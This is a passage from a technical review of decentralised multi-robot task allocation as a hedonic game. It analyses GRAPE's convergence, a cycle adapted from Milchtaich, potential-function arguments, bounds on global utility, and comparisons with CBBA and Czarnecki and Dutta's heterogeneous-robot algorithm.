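1. If it has not yet checked its current copy, it works out what it would get on each task, assuming that the other robots stay where the copy has them. If some task is strictly better than its own, it enters itself there, adds one to the counter and draws a new random number.
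2. It sends its copy, counter and random number to its neighbours and receives theirs.
3. It keeps whichever copy has the highest counter. If counters tie, the higher random number wins. A robot that adopts a neighbour's copy loses any move it has just made in its own, and checks the new copy on the next pass.

In the example with rewards of 12 and 10, suppose all three robots are in direct contact. On the first pass, each enters itself on task 1 in its own copy, with a counter of 1. They draw 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, so robot 2's copy wins, and the accepted partition has robot 2 on task 1 and the other two idle. Robots 1 and 3 now both prefer task 2 and enter themselves there. If robot 3 draws the higher number, its move is kept, and robot 1 then picks task 1. In total, the robots have made six entries, of which three have survived.

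One copy prevails because all the robots rank copies by the same rule, and two different copies have essentially no chance of tying exactly. If no robot makes a new move, the top copy spreads by one link per pass until every robot has it. A new move produces a copy with a higher counter, which replaces the one it came from. Two parts of a network may reach different stable partitions, and the robots then choose between them by the same rule. The procedure has no stopping rule, because a robot can tell that it is content with its own copy but not that all the others are content with theirs.

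### Running time and message size

Jang and colleagues measure running time in passes through this loop, which they call time steps. News of a move may take several steps to cross the network, and steps that only pass a copy along are called "dummy iterations". At most $d$ of these come before each move, where $d$ is the network's diameter, the number of links between the two robots that are furthest apart. In the worst case, the robots make on the order of $n^2$ moves and need on the order of $d\,n^2$ time steps. In each step a robot compares $m$ tasks and the void task, so its total computing time is on the order of $d\,m\,n^2$. The simulations were again much faster than the worst case, with only about three or four dummy iterations per move on sparse networks with average diameters of 36 to 92.

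Every message contains the whole partition, so message size grows with the number of robots. With 20 tasks and the void task, five bits are enough to record one robot's choice, so each message in a swarm of 1,000 would take about 625 bytes, plus the counter and the random number. Each message is small, but every robot sends one in each step, so total traffic per step grows with the square of the swarm's size even if each robot broadcasts only once. If a robot has to send a separate message to each neighbour, its traffic also grows with the number of neighbours.

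A robot can reduce communication by contacting only one neighbour per step. Information then takes up to $n$ steps to reach every robot, and the running time rises to the order of $n^3$. All of these running times are valid only if the bound of $n(n+1)/2$ moves holds for the decentralised algorithm.

### A cycle that the proof does not exclude

In the proof, each new robot waits until the earlier ones have settled, but the algorithm lets all the robots choose from the start. Jang and colleagues argue that this should save moves, because the robots no longer have to pass through a stable partition for every smaller group. However, the proof relies on those intermediate partitions. Without them, several tasks can be too crowded or too empty at once, and a robot that has moved may have good reason to move again.

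Milchtaich had already studied the same payoff structure in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions* (1996), which Jang and colleagues do not cite. Each player picks one option, and the player's payoff never rises as more players pick the same one. The players might be animals choosing where to feed. Milchtaich describes an experiment in which six sticklebacks, fed from both ends of a tank, divided themselves on average in proportion to the food supply, so that no fish could eat faster by switching ends. He added players one at a time to prove that a Nash equilibrium always exists, and got the same bound of $n(n+1)/2$ steps.

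Milchtaich also showed that players who are all present from the start can keep repeating the same cycle of choices, even if each always moves to its best option. His example has three players, which are robots here, and three tasks. The numbers below are simpler than his but rank the options in the same order.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 0 | 3 alone, 2 shared | 4 alone, 1 shared |
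| Robot 2 | 4 alone, 1 shared | 0 | 3 alone, 2 shared |
| Robot 3 | 3 alone, 2 shared | 4 alone, 1 shared | 0 |

Each robot has a favourite task and a second choice. Sharing a task with other robots greatly lowers the favourite's value to the robot, and lowers the second choice's value less. All the robots' preferences satisfy social inhibition. Suppose robot 1 starts on task 2, and robots 2 and 3 share task 1.

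| Move | Mover's utility | On task 1 | On task 2 | On task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 to task 3 | 3 → 4 | 2, 3 | nobody | 1 |
| Robot 2 to task 3 | 1 → 2 | 3 | nobody | 1, 2 |
| Robot 3 to task 2 | 3 → 4 | nobody | 3 | 1, 2 |
| Robot 1 to task 2 | 1 → 2 | nobody | 1, 3 | 2 |
| Robot 2 to task 1 | 3 → 4 | 2 | 1, 3 | nobody |
| Robot 3 to task 1 | 1 → 2 | 2, 3 | 1 | nobody |

After six moves, each the best available to the robot that made it, the robots are back where they began. Unlike in the chase between robots A and B, a stable partition exists here. Each robot could have its favourite task to itself and get 4, but the robots never reach that partition when they move in this order.

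Such a cycle requires at least three robots and three options. Milchtaich proved that any sequence of best replies must end if there are only two players, and that any sequence of profitable moves must end if there are only two options.

### The cycle in GRAPE's own algorithm

GRAPE starts with all the robots idle, and in this game each of the three would go straight to its favourite task. Adding a fourth robot is enough to change that. Suppose robot 4 can do only task 2 and stays there however crowded it is. On task 2, robots 1 and 3 each get the utilities in the table when robot 4 is there, and 5 when alone. Social inhibition still holds.

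All four robots start idle, and robot 1 chooses first. It takes task 2 for a utility of 5. Robot 4 joins it, which cuts robot 1's utility to 3. Robot 2 takes task 1. Robot 3 would get a utility of 1 if it joined robots 1 and 4 on task 2, but 2 if it joined robot 2 on task 1, so it chooses task 1. Robots 1, 2 and 3 are now where the cycle begins, and robot 4 never moves again.

GRAPE's tie-breaking does not always prevent this order. Jang and colleagues require only that a message can get from any robot to any other, and they allow one-way links. Suppose that robot 1 sends only to robot 4, 4 only to 2, 2 only to 3, and 3 only to 1. After each move, only one robot receives the updated assignment. That robot either moves, which gives its copy the highest counter in the network, or passes the copy on. Random numbers matter only when counters tie, and no other copy ties with the leading one. The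 leading copy travels round the ring, with robot 4 relaying it and the other three robots repeating the six moves forever.

The robots can also enter this loop when all four start at the same moment. This happens whenever robot 1 draws the highest first random number, followed by robots 3, 2 and 4, which has a 1 in 24 chance. No later draw can break the loop. The convergence theorem is therefore false for the decentralised algorithm under the paper's own assumptions. The simulations did not show the problem because their networks had two-way links and because their payoffs, for a separate reason, could not cycle.

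### What random order adds

Chance matters much more when every robot can hear every other and all act in step. Every robot that wants to move then enters its move at the same counter value, and the move with the highest random number wins, so each robot is equally likely to succeed. In the three-robot cycle, two robots always want to move. One robot's move continues the cycle, while the other's leads straight to a stable partition. The robots therefore settle after two moves on average, and have a 1 in 64 chance of completing even one round of six moves.

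Milchtaich proved a similar result for every game of this kind. From any starting point, some sequence of at most $r\,n(n+1)/2$ best replies ends in equilibrium, where $r$ is the number of options per player. If each player that wants to move always has some minimum chance of going next, the players will eventually follow such a sequence, so they reach an equilibrium with probability one.

This process may take a very long time, because the chance of picking the right robot many times in a row can be tiny. Milchtaich's argument gives no useful limit on the average number of moves. Ackermann and Röglin (2008), in *On the Convergence Time of the Best Response Dynamics*, studied the same process, in which the next mover is drawn at random from those that want to move. They proved good limits for some simple games where each player has only two options. If the options and players form a ring,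 as in the three-robot example, the average number of moves grows at most with the square of the number of players. If they form a tree, there is no cycle, and play ends within $2n^2$ moves in any order, where $n$ is the number of options.

For the general case, however, Ackermann and Röglin conjecture that in some games the average grows faster than any power of the number of players. They could not prove this, but their simulations of a specially built family of games support it. The conjecture is about badly chosen starting points. GRAPE always starts with idle robots, but this can still lead to a bad position, as the fourth robot shows.

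So for general preferences with social inhibition, a Nash stable partition always exists, and a central computer can find one within $n(n+1)/2$ moves. The robots could also find one themselves by joining in an agreed order, each waiting until the earlier ones have settled, but they would need a way to tell when everyone has settled. If all the robots choose from the start, moving in random order on a fully connected network, they eventually reach a stable partition, but nobody has proved that they do so in polynomial time.

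The starting partition also matters. Jang and colleagues extend their bound to robots that start from a random partition, by freezing all of them and freeing one at a time. But a robot that leaves a task leaves a gap, and the robot that fills it may open another gap elsewhere. Their argument covers only the first gap. Milchtaich's argument covers the whole series, in which one robot may move several times, so his bound is larger by a factor of $r$. The documentation of Space Simulator, a later program that includes GRAPE, describes an option to start from a partition based on which tasks are nearby, to speed up convergence.

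The guarantee that a stable assignment exists depends on every robot adding the same amount to the crowd. Milchtaich also considered players who add different amounts, as a large robot might. He found a game with three options and three players, weighted 1, 2 and 3, that has no equilibrium. Jang and colleagues mention that unequal robots with social inhibition often reached a stable assignment in their experiments, but they have not proved that such robots always will.

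### Why the tested payoffs cannot cycle

In GRAPE's tests, every robot had a utility of the form

$$u_i(t,p)=\frac{r(t,p)}{p}-c_i(t),$$

where $r(t,p)$ is the reward that $p$ robots earn on task $t$ and $c_i(t)$ is robot $i$'s cost of getting there. The cost differs between robots, but it does not depend on how many others are on the task. Mavronicolas, Milchtaich and colleagues (2007), in *Congestion games with player-specific constants*, treat games of this type as a class of their own, in which each resource has one function for everybody and each player combines it with a personal constant.

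These games have a potential. Write $f_t(p)=r(t,p)/p$ for a robot's share of the reward, with zero share and zero cost on the void task, and let

$$\Phi=\sum_t\sum_{k=1}^{p_t} f_t(k)\;-\;\sum_i c_i\big(t(i)\big).$$

The double sum is Rosenthal's potential from 1973 for players with identical payoffs, and the travel costs are subtracted from it. When robot $i$ moves from task $s$ to task $t$, the double sum loses its last term for $s$, which is $f_s(p_s)$, and gains a new term $f_t(p_t+1)$ for $t$. The cost changes from $c_i(s)$ to $c_i(t)$. Altogether,

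$$\Delta\Phi=\big[f_t(p_t+1)-c_i(t)\big]-\big[f_s(p_s)-c_i(s)\big],$$

which is exactly what robot $i$ gains. The moves must therefore end, whatever the order, the starting partition or the network. In the example with rewards of 12 and 10, $\Phi$ goes from 0 to 12, 22 and 28 as the three robots choose. The last move does nothing for global utility, which stays at 22, but it still raises $\Phi$ by the mover's gain of 6.

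This proof never uses social inhibition. If robots share a reward and each subtracts its own travel cost, they reach a Nash stable partition even when a robot's utility rises as others join its task. The proof depends on an extra robot changing the utility of everyone on the task by the same amount. That condition fails in Milchtaich's cycle, where sharing task 1 lowers robot 2's utility by 3 and robot 3's by 1. A designer would get such utilities by, for example, giving large robots a bigger penalty for crowding than small ones. Robots would still reach a Nash stable partition if each multiplied the shared reward by a positive personal factor for each task instead of subtracting a cost, because taking logarithms turns the factor into an added constant.

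The potential does not establish the bound of $n(n+1)/2$ moves. Ackermann and Röglin cite a limit of $n^2m$ best replies, in any order, for players with identical payoffs, but travel costs make the robots' payoffs differ. An engineer who needs a guaranteed limit could have the robots ignore gains smaller than some amount $\delta$. Since $\Phi$ is 0 when every robot is idle and each move adds at least $\delta$, there can be at most $\Phi_{\max}/\delta$ moves, where $\Phi_{\max}$ is the highest value $\Phi$ can take. However, some robots in the final partition may still be able to gain less than $\delta$ by moving.

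### Tasks that need a minimum number of robots

A task that needs at least $R_t$ robots is worth nothing to a smaller group, which violates social inhibition. Jang and colleagues deal with this by replacing the utility for group sizes up to $R_t$ with an artificial one, high enough that every robot prefers any task at or below its minimum number of robots to any task above its minimum.

If there are enough robots to meet all the minimums, then every Nash stable partition meets them. If one task were short of robots, some other task would have more than its minimum or some robot would be idle. A robot in either position would prefer to join the task that is short, so the partition would not be stable.

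The paper's example has 100 robots and three tasks, and the third task needs five robots but gives far less utility than the others. Under the original utilities, no robot would do it. Under the artificial ones, exactly five robots do, although each would get more of the original utility from another task. As with the history rule in the drone scheme, the result is Nash stable only under the changed utilities. Here, though, the designer changed them specifically to get the third task done, and the paper calculates global utility from the original ones.

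The artificial utility in that example depends on what each robot could earn elsewhere, so the payoffs are no longer a common share minus a personal cost, and the potential function does not apply. The designer could make it apply again by giving every robot on a task that has no more robots than its minimum the same large reward $K$, minus that robot's own travel cost. If $K$ outweighs every ordinary share and every difference in travel costs, robots still fill the minimums first, and the moves end whatever order the robots move in.

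## GRAPE: how good the stable assignment is

Even when no robot can gain by moving alone, global utility could be far below its maximum. Jang and colleagues proved that a Nash stable assignment achieves at least 50% of the highest possible global utility under two conditions:

1. Adding a robot to a task never lowers the total utility of the robots on it.
2. The preferences satisfy social inhibition.

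A newcomer may therefore reduce what its co-workers receive in total, but never by more than it gains. Robots that share a fixed reward equally, with no travel costs, meet both conditions, because their total stays the same as more join, while each one's share falls.

### Why a stable assignment reaches half of the best total

The proof compares a Nash stable assignment, with global utility $V$, to the best assignment, with global utility $V^*$. Let $t(i)$ be robot $i$'s task in the stable assignment, $t^*(i)$ its task in the best one, and $p_t$ the number of robots on task $t$ in the stable assignment. Suppose each robot whose two tasks differ has a copy that goes to $t^*(i)$ while the original stays on $t(i)$.

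1. Every task now has all the robots it has in the best assignment, and perhaps others. Extra robots never lower a task's total, so the originals and copies together get at least $V^*$.
2. Each original has at least as many co-workers as in the stable assignment. Because of social inhibition it gets no more than it did there, so the originals together get at most $V$.
3. Each copy shares its task with at least the $p_{t^*(i)}$ robots that were already there, so it gets at most $u_i(t^*(i),\,p_{t^*(i)}+1)$. Robot $i$ could have had that much by moving there alone. Since the assignment was stable, this is no more than the robot already gets on $t(i)$. No robot's utility is negative, because the void task is always open to it, so the copies together also get at most $V$.

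Therefore $V^*\le 2V$.

The third step gives a slightly stronger bound than the theorem. Only robots that the best assignment would place elsewhere have copies, so the gap $V^*-V$ is at most what those robots earn in the stable assignment. If they earn a tenth of $V$, the best assignment is at most 10% better.

The proof covers any Nash stable assignment, however the robots reached it. It gives no guarantee for robots that are still switching tasks, including those stuck in a cycle like the one in the previous section.

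### An example close to 50%

These two conditions don't allow a guarantee better than one half. Suppose there are ten robots, one large task with a reward of 10, and nine small tasks with a reward of 0.99 each. Robots on the same task share its reward equally. The first robot takes the large task and gets 10. The second would get 10/2 = 5 there and 0.99 on a small task, so it takes the large task too. Even the tenth robot gets 10/10 = 1, which is more than 0.99.

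All ten robots end up on the large task and earn 10 in total. With one robot on each task they would earn 10 + 9 × 0.99 = 18.91, so the stable assignment earns 53% of the maximum. In general, with $n$ robots, one task with a reward of $n$, and $n-1$ tasks with a reward just under 1, the robots earn $n$ when almost $2n-1$ is possible. For 100 robots that is just over 50%. The order of moves makes no difference, because a robot can always get at least 1 on the large task.

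The equal split causes this loss because it gives nine robots a share of a reward that one robot could have earned alone. If each robot's utility were its marginal contribution, the second robot would get nothing for joining the large task and would take a small one. The others would do the same, and the team would reach the best assignment.

### When an extra robot lowers the total

Travel costs can break the first condition. Suppose ten robots can join a single task with a reward of 10, and the trip costs each robot 1. One robot alone would earn 9. A second robot would get 10/2 − 1 = 4, so it joins, which lowers the team's total to 8. Robots keep joining until nine are on the task, each with 10/9 − 1 ≈ 0.11. The tenth stays idle because it would gain nothing by joining. Global utility is now 1, compared with a possible 9. With a reward of 100 and 100 robots, global utility would still end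 at 1, compared with a possible 99. Therefore, no fixed percentage of the best possible utility can be guaranteed when there are travel costs.

Rewards that rise with the number of robots don't prevent this. If $p$ robots split a reward of $10\log_2(p+1)$ equally, the fifteenth adds only 0.93 to the reward but receives a share of 2.67. If the trip subtracts 2 from its utility, it gains 0.67 by joining and lowers global utility by 1.07.

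The "peaked" reward violates the condition even without travel costs, because it falls once a task has more than its desired number of robots. In one of the paper's examples, the reward for a task is 60 when 15 robots work on it, but would be only 12 with 60 robots. Each robot would still get 0.2, which is more than it would get from the void task, so all 60 would stay if there were no other task.

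Every robot in GRAPE's tests subtracted a travel cost, so the 50% guarantee does not strictly cover those tests. For such cases, Jang and colleagues derived a bound that depends on the final assignment and the utilities. Write $p_t^{+i}$ for the number of robots on task $t$ once robot $i$ is there, which is $p_t$ if it already was and $p_t+1$ if it was not. Then

$$\frac{V}{V^*}\;\ge\;\frac{V}{V+\lambda},\qquad \lambda=\sum_t\,\max_{i,\,p}\;p\,\big[u_i(t,p)-u_i(t,p_t^{+i})\big].$$

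By Nash stability, robot $i$ gets at least what it would get by moving alone to the task it has in the best assignment. That may be less than it would get in the best assignment, where the task might have fewer robots. The bracket measures this shortfall. Summed over all the robots, the shortfalls are at least as large as the gap between $V^*$ and $V$. Nobody knows the team sizes in the best assignment, so $\lambda$ uses the worst robot and the worst team size for each task. The bound holds for any payoffs because the argument does not use social inhibition.

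In the example with ten robots and one large task, $\lambda=9$ and the bound is 10/19, or 52.6%, and the true figure is 52.9%. In the example with travel costs, the bound is 10% and the true figure is 11%. With many tasks, however, the bound can be far below the true figure, because it adds up worst cases that cannot all occur together. Suppose 320 robots divide evenly among 20 tasks with equal fixed rewards and no travel costs. They collect every reward, so the assignment is the best possible, but the bound is only 52%.

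An operator who wants to use the bound also has to collect every robot's utilities, which GRAPE's robots don't normally exchange.

### Tasks that need a minimum number of robots

Suppose a task needs five robots and is worth nothing with fewer. A robot that goes there alone gets zero, the same as staying idle, and GRAPE's robots move only for a strict gain. They all start idle, so if this is the only task, they stay idle however valuable it is. This assignment is Nash stable, and its global utility is zero.

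The artificial utilities described in the previous section, which Jang and colleagues call dummy utilities, get the robots out of this trap, but only if there are enough robots to meet all the minimums at once.

Suppose there are eight robots and two tasks that need at least five each. The artificial utility that Jang and colleagues use in their example gives a robot the same value on every task and for any number of robots up to the minimum. With four robots on each task, a robot that switched would become the fifth on the other task and gain nothing. The 4–4 split is therefore stable and finishes neither task, although eight robots could finish one of them.

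A 5–3 split is also stable, so the outcome depends on how the robots break ties. If they choose one after another, and each tosses a coin while both tasks have fewer than five robots, they end up with four on each task 27% of the time. Social inhibition also allows the artificial utility to fall with each additional robot. One of the five robots in a 5–3 split would then gain by becoming the fourth on the other task, so only the worse 4–4 split would be stable.

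A designer who expects a shortage of robots could rank the tasks by giving task 1 a higher artificial utility than task 2. If the robots were split 4–4, a robot on task 2 would then gain by becoming the fifth on task 1, which would get task 1 done. The other three would wait at task 2 for reinforcements. If travel costs were included, the gap between the two artificial utilities would have to exceed any difference in those costs.

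Artificial utilities also weaken the bound on global utility. Jang and colleagues calculate $\lambda$ from the artificial utilities and multiply the bound by a second factor, $V/(V+\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the amount by which the artificial utilities inflate the global utility of the final assignment.

The guarantee can be very loose. Suppose 100 robots share three tasks. Two are worth 500 points each and have no minimum number of robots, while the third is worth 5 points and needs five robots. GRAPE sends five robots to the third task and 95 to the other two, which collects all 1,005 points. But the artificial utility has to exceed the 500 points a robot could get alone on a 500-point task. If it is 501, the two factors are about 22% and 29%, so the formula guarantees only 6% for an assignment that is the best possible.

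Defining a task's requirement as a number of robots is also crude when some robots can do more work than others. *Game-theoretical approach to heterogeneous multi-robot task assignment problem with minimum workload requirements* studies how to find the lowest-cost assignment that gives each task its minimum amount of work when robots have different work capacities and costs.

Some improvements require several robots to move at the same time, and the idle trap is one case of this wider problem. In *Collaborative Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Through Iterative Clustering*, Martin, Butler and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can worsen the result of a hedonic game. They simulated 50 robots of three types and 25 tasks, with at most three robots on a task. Each extra robot added more than the one before on some tasks and less on others. The robots used marginal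 contributions instead of GRAPE's equal shares, so every move raised global utility.

Across 100 tests, the hedonic game reached 71.7% of the best solution that any of the methods found, and 78.1% in its best test. It finished within 0.1 seconds, but more time didn't help because no robot could gain by moving alone. Martin and colleagues propose a method that forms small clusters of up to six robots and three tasks, finds the best assignment within each, and then forms new clusters. This allows several robots to move together. Their method reached 95.2% after 0.1 seconds and 99.6% after two seconds. However, the clustering runs centrally, and they leave a decentralised version for future work.

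### What the GRAPE experiments measured

Jang and colleagues placed tasks at random in a square 1,000 metres wide, and robots in a 250-metre square inside it. They ran 100 random cases for most settings. Most of the networks were sparse, with just enough two-way links to connect all the robots.

To measure quality directly, they compared GRAPE with a brute-force search for 12 robots and three tasks. Each robot has four options, including the void task, so there are $4^{12}$ assignments, or about 16.8 million. They describe GRAPE's results as near-optimal in almost all cases, for both peaked rewards and rewards with diminishing returns.

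The tests with peaked rewards were easier than they look. Jang and colleagues set each task's desired number of robots in proportion to its peak reward, and made these numbers add up to the size of the swarm, apart from rounding. Each robot therefore gets the same reward at any task that has its desired number. If one task had too many robots and another too few, a robot on the first would gain by moving to the second. Without rounding and travel costs, every stable assignment would therefore give each task exactly its desired number of robots, and would also be the best assignment. The tests do not show how GRAPE performs with many more robots than the tasks need.

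Brute force was impossible for larger swarms, so Jang and colleagues calculated the instance-specific bound instead. They tested 80 to 320 robots with 20 tasks, and 160 robots with 5 to 20 tasks. On average, the bound stayed above 60–70%. It showed no consistent trend with the number of robots or tasks, and didn't depend on the communication network. The true figures are at least as high as the bounds and may be much higher.

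In the three runs with 320 robots and five tasks, the robots started in a circle, a skewed circle or a square. The runs took 1,355, 1,380 and 1,295 iterations respectively, or about four per robot, far fewer than the worst-case bound. Each robot could communicate with others within 50 metres. The networks were better connected than those in the main tests, and steps that only passed information along added just 20–30% to the number of iterations.

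In the main tests, the number of iterations per robot grew linearly with the swarm's size, so the total still grew with the square of that size. But the slope was much lower than the one-half in the worst-case bound. On fully connected networks it was about 0.0005, so going from 80 to 320 robots added only about 0.12 iterations per robot. Sparse networks needed more iterations, because robots in the middle could change their choices while information from one end was still travelling to the other. Having more tasks reduced the number of iterations, probably because fewer robots preferred the same task.

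### Lost robots, new tasks and broken links

To test how GRAPE adapts to changes, Jang and colleagues started from a stable assignment of 160 robots to ten tasks. They then removed or added up to half of the robots, or up to half of the tasks, and counted the iterations until the assignment was stable again.

Adding more robots required more iterations, as the theory predicts. Removing robots had no clear effect on the number. A missing robot makes its task less crowded, which leaves no robot worse off and attracts only a few from other tasks. Removing tasks took more iterations than adding them, because every robot on a removed task had to find a new one, while a new task drew away only some of the robots.

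In all these tests, the number of extra iterations was of the same order as the number of robots. If 80 new robots joined one at a time, and each waited for the others to settle, the theoretical limit would be 16,040 iterations.

In another test, a randomly chosen fraction of the robots, ranging from zero to 80%, stopped computing and communicating at each time step. Jang and colleagues report 40 robots and five tasks in their text, but 160 robots and ten tasks in the figure's caption. The number of iterations and the bound on quality stayed about the same, but the robots took more time steps because messages had to wait for a working link. When 80% of the robots are out, both robots on any given link are working in only about 4% of the steps.

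The silent robots in this test were soon working again because each step had a new random selection. But if a robot broke down permanently, the other robots' copies of the partition would still list it as working on its task, and GRAPE's algorithm has no step that removes it. In the tests with lost robots, Jang and colleagues themselves removed the robots from the problem, so the swarm did not have to detect the loss.

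### Comparisons with auctions

The original GRAPE paper does not compare GRAPE with another decentralised method. Jang (2024) made such a comparison in *SPACE*, which also provides a simulator for testing these methods. He points out that earlier tests in which new tasks were added, including GRAPE's, often measured only how long the robots took to agree again. In SPACE, the robots travel, work on tasks and finish them while new tasks appear.

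Jang compared GRAPE with the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), in which robots bid for lists of tasks to do one after another, and with a greedy rule, in which each robot takes the nearest task that no neighbour has claimed. The missions began with 250 tasks, and 50 more appeared every 1,000 seconds until there were 400 in all. Jang ran each method with 10, 30 and 50 robots and with three communication ranges, 100 times per combination.

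One robot was enough for any of these tasks, so he had to change GRAPE's utilities to keep the robots apart. With reward $R_t$ and travel cost $c_i(t)$, robot $i$ gets

$$u_i(t,p)=\frac{R_t}{p}-c_i(t)\,p^{100}.$$

For a robot alone on a task, this is the usual reward minus travel cost. A second robot multiplies the travel cost by $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, so the robots avoid sharing. According to the SPACE Simulator documentation, robots may still share when few tasks are nearby.

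With 50 robots and the longest communication range, CBBA finished the missions fastest, while GRAPE's robots travelled the least. A longer range made CBBA and the greedy rule faster but GRAPE slower. In CBBA, a robot can start work when its own list of tasks has settled, whereas in Jang's version of GRAPE it waits until its copy of the whole partition agrees with its neighbours' copies. A change anywhere in the partition can therefore delay a robot using GRAPE, even if it involves a task the robot doesn't want, and a longer range exposes the robot to more such changes. Jang warns against generalising from these settings, which are not the kind of problem GRAPE was designed for.

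*MATE-BT* (Lee, Gi and colleagues, 2026) presents a control system for mixed groups of robots and includes a fairer test of GRAPE. Jang was also part of this team. In simulations with five firefighting robots, they compared GRAPE with CBBA, with a simpler auction for one task at a time, and with a decentralised form of the Hungarian method. Each fire was put out at a rate proportional to the number of robots fighting it. The table shows average mission times and total distances over 15 runs.

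| Fires | Time, GRAPE | Time, other three | Distance, GRAPE | Distance, other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, spread out | 104 s | 101–104 s | 397 m | 243–338 m |
| 25, in clusters | 106 s | 84–94 s | 377 m | 157–292 m |
| Five batches of five | 227 s | 156–181 s | 1,040 m | 351–479 m |
| Three large fires | 60 s | 86–87 s | 113 m | 45–46 m |

GRAPE was much faster on the three large fires. The other methods put at most one robot on each fire, so at least two of the five robots were idle. Five robots working constantly would have needed about three-fifths as long as the other methods took, or 52 seconds. GRAPE came close to that, at 60 seconds, despite the extra travel.

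On small fires, cooperation helped little and required a lot of driving. GRAPE was slowest when the fires came in batches, and its robots covered more than twice the distance of any other method's. Lee and colleagues attribute the distances to whole coalitions moving from fire to fire. With CBBA, some robots instead dealt with several fires in turn while others waited. GRAPE's robots travelled farthest in all four cases, whereas in SPACE they had travelled least, probably because the penalty on sharing there made them spread out instead of travelling to the same tasks.

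## Teams that need particular types of robot: starting from a matching

GRAPE's robots consider how many others are on a task but not what they can do. That isn't enough for a job that needs three vacuuming robots and one mopping robot, because a fourth vacuuming robot cannot mop. Czarnecki (2019), in *Hedonic Coalition Formation for Task Allocation with Heterogeneous Robots*, developed a hedonic game for such jobs, and Czarnecki and Dutta (2021), in *Scalable hedonic coalition formation for task allocation with heterogeneous robots*, analysed and tested it more fully. Their algorithm matches each task with one well-suited robot, then adds the other robots before letting any switch tasks.

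### Paying robots for what a task still needs

Each robot has a set of capabilities, such as sensors or tools, with no duplicates. Each task has a list of capabilities that it requires, and may need several robots with the same one. When robot $i$ considers task $t$, let $I$ be the number of its capabilities that the task needs and $O$ the number that it would leave unused. Its utility is

$$u_i(t)=\max(0,\;bI-pO)\;+\;\Big(1-\frac{d_i(t)}{D}\Big).$$

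The first term measures how well the robot's equipment matches what the task needs. In most of the tests $b$ was 1 and $p$ was 0.1, so a robot with a camera, a gripper and a laser scanner gets 1.9 for a task that needs the camera and gripper, and 0.8 for one that needs only the scanner. The second term reverses the travel distance so that closer tasks score higher. $d_i(t)$ is the distance to the task, and $D$ is slightly more than the diagonal of the area, which keeps this "closeness" between 0 and 1.

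The printed formula compares a robot with everything the task needs. Czarnecki and Dutta add that a robot must account for what others in its coalition already supply, so a second mopping robot gets no value from mopping a room that needs only one. The preferences are therefore not anonymous.

With these weights, a robot with a single capability prefers any task that still needs it to any task that doesn't, because the reward of 1 outweighs any difference in closeness. If every robot has a single capability and there are enough robots of each type, every Nash stable assignment meets every task's needs. If one task lacked a robot of some type, another task would have a spare robot of that type, which would gain by moving.

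### The algorithm, with two types of robot

The algorithm has three stages:

1. It scores every pairing of a robot with a task by the robot's utility. It then looks for a robot and a task that are each other's best remaining option, pairs them, and repeats this until every task has one robot. This is a weighted bipartite matching, "bipartite" because every link joins a member of one set (robots) to a member of another (tasks).
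2. Each remaining robot joins the task that gives it the highest utility.
3. Of the robots that would gain by switching, the one with the lowest utility moves to the task it likes best. This repeats until no robot would gain.

The first stage uses a fast approximate matching. The Hungarian method would find the matching with the highest total, but its running time grows with the cube of the combined number of robots and tasks.

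Suppose room 1 needs three vacuuming robots, and room 2 needs one vacuuming robot and one mopping robot. The team has three vacuuming robots, V1 to V3, and one mopping robot, M.

| Robot | Closeness to room 1 | Closeness to room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| V2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| V3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| M | 0.3 | 0.6 |

V1 and room 1 are each other's best option, with a utility of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. V2 is the best remaining robot for room 2, with a utility of 1.7. V3 then chooses room 1, where it gets 1.4, because it would get only 0.6 in room 2, where V2 already vacuums. M goes to room 2 and gets 1.6. The global utility is 6.6.

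Room 1 still has a place for a vacuuming robot, so V2 moves there and raises its utility from 1.7 to 1.8. V3 then takes the place V2 left in room 2, raising its own utility from 1.4 to 1.6. No robot can now gain by moving, and global utility is 6.9. One place in room 1 stays empty because the team is one robot short.

If room 1 needed only two vacuuming robots, the first two stages would give the same result, but V2 could not move because V1 and V3 would have filled both places. V2 and V3 would both gain by swapping rooms, but neither would gain by moving alone, so the team would stay at 6.6.

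Czarnecki and Dutta's example uses Roombas, which vacuum, and Bravas, which mop. The first room needs three Roombas and one Brava, the second needs one of each, and all the robots start midway between the rooms. Their algorithm sent four Roombas and both Bravas to the first room and one Roomba to the second, leaving the second room without a Brava to mop it.

This result is not Nash stable if robots count only unmet needs, because the spare Brava would gain 1 by going to the second room, which is just as close. If robots ignored each other, as the printed formula implies, the result would be stable. But then each robot would take its favourite task, and every stable assignment would be the best possible. In tests with the same weights, the algorithm averaged only 78% to 91% of the best. Either the example and the tests used different utilities, or the program did not always reach a stable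 assignment.

### Does the switching end?

To show that a stable assignment exists, Czarnecki and Dutta use a result by Bilò and colleagues on fractional hedonic games. In these games, an agent's utility is the average value it assigns to the members of its coalition. If no value is negative, putting all the agents in one coalition is stable, because an agent that left would be alone and get nothing. That reasoning does not apply to robots and tasks, because a robot that leaves a crowded task can earn a reward at another one.

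To show that the switching ends, they suppose that one robot keeps moving forever while all the others are content. A newcomer never makes a task more attractive to other robots, so once the robot has moved to its favourite task, it has no reason to leave, which contradicts the assumption. However, a single robot would stop under any preferences if nothing changed around it. The difficulty arises when several robots keep disturbing each other, as in Milchtaich's three-robot cycle. The preferences in that cycle satisfy social inhibition, so the fact that newcomers never make a task more attractive does not guarantee that the switching ends.

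Czarnecki and Dutta also describe their game as a potential game, without giving the function. One does exist if robots count only unmet needs and the utility has no cut-off at zero. Since $bI-pO=(b+p)I-p(I+O)$, and $I+O$ is the robot's total number of capabilities, which never changes, only the needs that the robot fills and its closeness affect its choice. Let $s_{t,q}$ be the number of robots with capability $q$ that task $t$ needs, $c_{t,q}$ the number it has, and $a_i(t)$ robot $i$'s closeness to $t$. The potential is

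$$\Phi=(b+p)\sum_t\sum_q\min(c_{t,q},\,s_{t,q})\;+\;\sum_i a_i\big(t(i)\big).$$

The double sum counts the needs the team has filled. When a robot moves, this count loses the needs that only that robot was filling at its old task and gains those it fills at the new one. $\Phi$ therefore rises by exactly what the robot gains, so the moves must end from any starting point. When every robot has one capability and the cut-off stays in place, the right factor is $b$ instead of $b+p$, and with this change $\Phi$ goes from 6.6 to 6.7 and then 6.9 in the example above.

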